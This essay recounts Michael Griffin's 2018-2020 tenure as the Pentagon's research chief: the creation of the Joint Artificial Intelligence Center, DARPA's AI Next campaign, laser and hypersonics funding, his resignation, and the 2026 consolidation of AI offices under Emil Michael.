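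The only figure he gave for AI was the $2 billion for AI Next. Even if DARPA had spent all of it in a single year, it would have been less than that year's hypersonics request. But AI Next was one agency's research campaign, and the figure leaves out the AI projects of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the military services. Flight tests also destroy expensive hardware, so a hypersonics program would probably cost more than an equally important AI program.

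Any total for AI would depend on what it included. Griffin offered the driverless supply truck to Peters as a use of AI, and in April 2018 it would have come under machine learning, because autonomy was not on the list. By March 2019 autonomy was a separate priority, and an official could have counted the same truck there. Counting autonomy as AI makes the AI effort look larger without any added spending. The hundreds of projects across the department that used AI in some part raise the same difficulty, since most of a missile with a machine-learning component is not AI.

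Griffin ranked directed energy second, but its funding is harder to reconcile with that position. The Senate Armed Services Committee record includes a fiscal 2019 request of $69.53 million for a program, run from his office, to raise the power of lasers. The services had laser programs too, so this was only part of the total. But it was a small sum for a central effort, and he had promised senators a 100-kilowatt weapon within a few years. In 2019 he said four teams were on the way to building 300-kilowatt lasers by 2022.

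Emil Michael's four priorities of late 2025, which include AI, are all on Griffin's March 2019 list if drones are counted under autonomy. AI now also has its own senior official, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief data and artificial intelligence officer. He was one of the two officials beside Michael when Michael testified at a House hearing transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*.

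## Pentagon AI programs under Griffin, the 2020 departure and the record

In April 2018 Griffin had heard that 592 Defense Department projects used AI in some way. He gave the figure to both the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, but warned the House committee that he could not verify it. He said the department needed to bring some focus to this work, which ranged from basic research to tools that troops could use the next day. At a roundtable with industry that June, Representative James Langevin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for emerging threats, complained of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI. He recalled the complaint at a hearing on December 11, 2018, according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019).

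Griffin's figure is a poor measure of how much AI the Pentagon had, because it included all projects that had AI "as some piece of them." At the December hearing, Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, said that some of these programs looked more like business analytics than machine learning when examined. Langevin then asked what the department was doing to agree on a common vocabulary for AI, but Deasy answered a different part of the question. Eight months after Griffin gave the figure, the Pentagon apparently still had no agreed way to decide which projects to count.

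### The AI center goes to another office

The proposed remedy was a joint AI center, an idea that predated Griffin's tenure. In October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board called for a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the board, told the House Armed Services Committee that this proposal had gained more traction than any of the board's others. He wanted the center to work with one or more universities.

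Griffin testified just after Mattis had committed the department to creating the center. He told the House that he believed the center "comes under my area", and that his staff were working that week on its structure, leader and location. They also had to choose its projects, since he did not think all 592 belonged there. He considered the most important question to be how the center would fit into an AI strategy for the department and the nation that the Pentagon was due to give Congress in about two months. When Senator Gary Peters asked whether legislation would help, Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department could manage with its existing authority.

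The strategy reached Congress in June, roughly on Griffin's schedule, but he was not given the center. On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan instead ordered Deasy to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Military Times (2018) reported that Deasy was new to the Pentagon and had been chief information officer at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Griffin had mentioned in April that a new information chief was coming from the financial industry, which he described as good news for cyber defense.

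Shanahan wanted the JAIC to give the whole department common standards, shared data, reusable tools and a pool of experts. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the military services would have to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but would keep control of smaller ones. This exempted a lot of work, including any initiative the size of Google's first contract on Project Maven, a $9 million deal to help the Pentagon use AI to analyze surveillance video. Shanahan made Maven the first of the JAIC's "National Mission Initiatives", the projects it would run directly.

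Griffin's office was to "continue to promote development of new AI technologies, systems, and concepts." That wording gave little authority to Griffin, who wanted the power to direct funding and programs. Larry Lewis, who directed an AI center at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense that Griffin's role was not yet clear and that the Pentagon would have to work it out over time.

Breaking Defense published the memo but reported no reason for choosing the chief information officer. The best clue is Deasy's December testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, in which he called the department's plans for AI and for cloud computing "mutually reinforcing, mutually dependent undertakings." The new center would need storage, computing power and data in compatible formats, and he was already responsible for information technology across the department. Lewis had pointed out in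 June that the Pentagon did not always keep the data its many surveillance systems collected, and that machine-learning programs often could not read what it kept.

This was a sensible reason to involve Deasy, but it does not explain why Griffin could not have led the center with Deasy's help. Griffin had told the House in April that he had Shanahan's "unequivocal support", and the decision does not necessarily mean he had lost it. In December, after the decision, Deasy also argued that AI needed both a "maniacal focus" on getting things running now and an intense focus on where the science was going. If Shanahan thought the same, he may have doubted that a research office would be good at getting things running.

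### How the two offices divided the work

Deasy testified in December with Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, who described how the work was divided by timeframe. The JAIC would handle what the department could use soon. The Defense Innovation Unit (formerly Defense Innovation Unit Experimental), part of Griffin's organization, would look for commercial products that could be ready in 12 to 24 months. DARPA would work on problems that companies would not solve because they were too hard or did not matter to commercial customers.

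The arrangement left Griffin's side with some influence over practical AI. One of the JAIC's first projects was predictive maintenance, which uses data from aircraft, ships and vehicles to anticipate breakdowns. The JAIC planned to build on commercial tools that the Defense Innovation Unit had already found. Another early project applied lessons from Maven to hurricanes and wildfires.

By then the JAIC had nearly 30 people. Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee, asked Deasy how the department would bring its hundreds of AI projects into the center. He said the JAIC would reduce duplicated tools and processes, citing predictive maintenance as an example. A staff of 30 could hardly have managed hundreds of projects, so shared tools were probably the more realistic goal. But shared tools would not have provided the common direction that Griffin had called for in April,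 because each service would still decide what to build below the $15 million threshold.

### AI Next

DARPA's largest AI effort of the period was AI Next. The agency's director, Steven Walker, announced it on September 7, 2018, at the end of a symposium for DARPA's 60th anniversary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reports that he called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of the agency's AI investments. DARPA's own summary, *AI Next*, lists more than $2 billion for about 50 "new and existing programs". Porter put the annual amount at roughly $400 million.

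When it announced the campaign, DARPA (2018) said that its first wave of AI research, which began in the 1960s, had produced programs that followed hand-written rules for narrow tasks. Third-wave systems were meant to reason in context so that they could work with people as partners. Porter was more cautious, telling the House Armed Services Committee that the aim was systems that could reason as humans do "at least to some extent."

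Much of the campaign dealt with known weaknesses in machine learning. Porter told the committee that researchers at Berkeley had put tape on stop signs and caused an AI system to read them as 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. An enemy could try similar tricks on a military system, and DARPA made defending against them one of the main lines of research. It also wanted algorithms that could learn from less data, because people had to label the data by hand, and China had set up entire workplaces to do this. In more mundane programs, DARPA hoped to automate security clearance vetting and the approval of new software for military use.

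The most unusual part may have been the speed of DARPA's AI Exploration program. DARPA promised researchers their money within 90 days of publishing an idea. In the first round it made 16 awards of about $1 million each, for attempts to build the laws of physics into machine learning so that a system would need fewer examples. DARPA could already move at the speed Griffin had been asking of the rest of the Pentagon.

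Porter told Stefanik that the United States was ahead of China in AI but in danger of losing its lead. As evidence, she cited the depth of talent at American universities, which she attributed to decades of funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, including periods when others had lost interest in AI. Her comparison was clearer than the one Griffin had offered in 2018, though talent is only one measure and is weak evidence of which military was using AI better.

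Griffin deserves limited credit for AI Next. Walker reported to him, and Griffin promoted the campaign to Congress in 2019. But Walker announced it, and his agency, DARPA, ran it, largely by continuing existing research programs. Griffin's clearest decision of his own on AI was to have the assistant director for AI report directly to him and Porter.

### Reliability and human control

In his oral testimony to the two committees in April 2018, Griffin said nothing about human control of weapons or wider risks from AI. Those hearings were mostly about how to buy technology faster, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought.

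Porter came closest to setting out his office's view of reliability. She told the House Armed Services Committee in December that there had been a lot of hype about AI, and that the office's position was that "we must not abandon the tenets of scientific rigor and discipline." She warned that a system trained on internet pictures would generally do worse on drone or satellite images. Current systems also could not explain their answers, which made them hard to trust, and DARPA was working on this through its Explainable AI program. Her testimony fits Griffin's description of AI that spring as an infant.

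Apart from whether these systems worked, there was already a dispute in 2018 over whether the military should use them to help kill people. Google decided to leave Project Maven after employees objected that its technology could help the military choose targets for drone strikes. At the April hearing, Stefanik asked Schmidt about the technology industry's doubts. He could not discuss Maven, because both Google and the Pentagon had kept him out of the matter, but he told the House Armed Services Committee that the industry would probably agree on principles for the appropriate use of AI. He expected Griffin's teams to use these principles as a guide.

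Shanahan wrote in the JAIC's founding memo that the department had to pursue AI boldly "while ensuring strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety." Because he put the center under Deasy, the work of carrying out that commitment fell mainly to people outside Griffin's office.

### The resignations

Griffin and Porter told their staff on June 23, 2020, that they would leave on July 10. *Griffin to step down* (Sherman, 2020) reports that they sent a single email from his account and wrote that it came equally from both of them. "A private-sector opportunity has presented itself to us," they wrote, and they had decided to pursue it together, but they did not name the opportunity. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Missile Defense Agency under Griffin, told Reuters that they were setting up their own company.

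The Washington Times (2020) reported that the departures followed growing criticism in Congress of how the two had overseen their department, and that they were the third and fourth senior officials to leave the Pentagon in about a week. The American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter (AIP, 2020) found no immediate reports that particular tensions or events had caused the resignations. Griffin may have been tired of the criticism, but the timing alone does not show that it led him to resign. A joint business venture could plausibly explain why both left on the same day.

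Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, took over as acting under secretary on July 13. He was 33 and had never worked in defense. AIP called him an unusual choice to oversee a research, development and testing portfolio of more than $100 billion.

### Judging the tenure

Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Griffin and Porter left "a legacy of excellence in the research and development of technology". Officials usually praise departing colleagues, so his statement is weak evidence of how well the two did. Griffin's own standard, whether he reached his goals, is a more demanding test.

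By that test, the laser Griffin had promised for an Army vehicle is the clearest disappointment. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the current research chief, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had pursued directed energy for decades and was "close to truly fielding these systems at scale" (Michael 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*). Fielding lasers at scale is harder than putting one on a truck, and Griffin was in office for less than two and a half years, so his successors share the responsibility. Still, eight years is much longer than the few Griffin had asked for.

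The record is better for hypersonics. In 2018 Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it was unacceptable that DARPA had basically one wind tunnel it could use for hypersonic research, at a NASA center in Virginia. He said at least 20 other test ranges and facilities had been similarly neglected, and he asked the senators to take his requests for money seriously even though the work was unglamorous. By 2026 Michael could report new test sites and two flights of a recoverable hypersonic test vehicle 24 days apart, close to the pace Griffin had demanded from the Navy.

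It's hard to say how much of this was Griffin's doing. He pressed for hypersonics more than for anything else, but some of the repair had begun before he could have had much effect. The Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges, had already secured $350 million for hypersonic testing by the spring of 2018. Three changes of administration or leadership also came between his tenure and the 2026 flights.

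Michael complained that the 14 critical technology areas he inherited were too many to allow any real choice among them, and he cut the list to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information technology, directed energy, and hypersonics. Griffin's list of ten was already long, and his successors made it longer, but Griffin avoided part of the problem by saying openly which technology came first.

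### The AI office moves under the research chief

The arrangement Shanahan made in 2018 no longer exists. The Pentagon folded the JAIC into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. By May 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had placed this office and the Defense Innovation Unit under Emil Michael. Michael's title is now Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, because the Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. A memorandum summarized in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also made him the department's "single" chief technology officer.

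Most of the organizations that Michael listed under him, including the Defense Innovation Unit, had also been under Griffin. The innovation unit must have left at some point after Griffin, because Hegseth had to move it back. The important addition is the AI office, which gives Michael control over both AI research and the office that puts AI into use. Griffin expected the same control in April 2018 but did not get it.

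That office now operates on a scale that the early JAIC could not have attempted. Michael reported that GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, attracted more than 1.4 million users in its first five months. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a task that used to take six to nine months. The number of users does not show how useful the platform is, and Michael did not say how good the order was. But the example supports the view Griffin and Schmidt shared in 2018 that the Pentagon would have to draw on what companies were building.

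Michael argues for a single chief on the grounds that separate organizations had duplicated one another's work and failed to get good technology to troops. One official over both research and deployment can settle a dispute about who should pay to turn a DARPA project into a working system without sending it to the deputy secretary. The danger is that an under secretary who has to show results from an AI platform with more than a million users will neglect long-term research, much as the program managers Griffin had described passed over new technology. Under Deasy and Porter's division, each job at least had a separate official to defend it.

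The realignment left in place the limit Griffin complained about most. The offices under Michael belong to the Secretary's side of the Pentagon, so moving them does not give him command of Army, Navy or Air Force programs. Michael wrote that his six priorities "mandate" how the department allocates its investments. That sounds stronger than Griffin's power to advise, but Griffin at first described his own role in similar terms.

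Congress has given Michael much more money than Griffin had for buying and fielding new technology quickly. In 2018 Griffin told Senator Jeanne Shaheen in a written answer that Congress had not yet provided dedicated funds for the new rapid-prototyping powers, and that a flexible account for moving successful prototypes into major programs would help. Congress gave Michael's program for this work $1 billion in President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The program delivered more than $800 million to 32 projects in the year before his testimony. The money is still less than 1 percent of the research and development portfolio that Kratsios took over in 2020.
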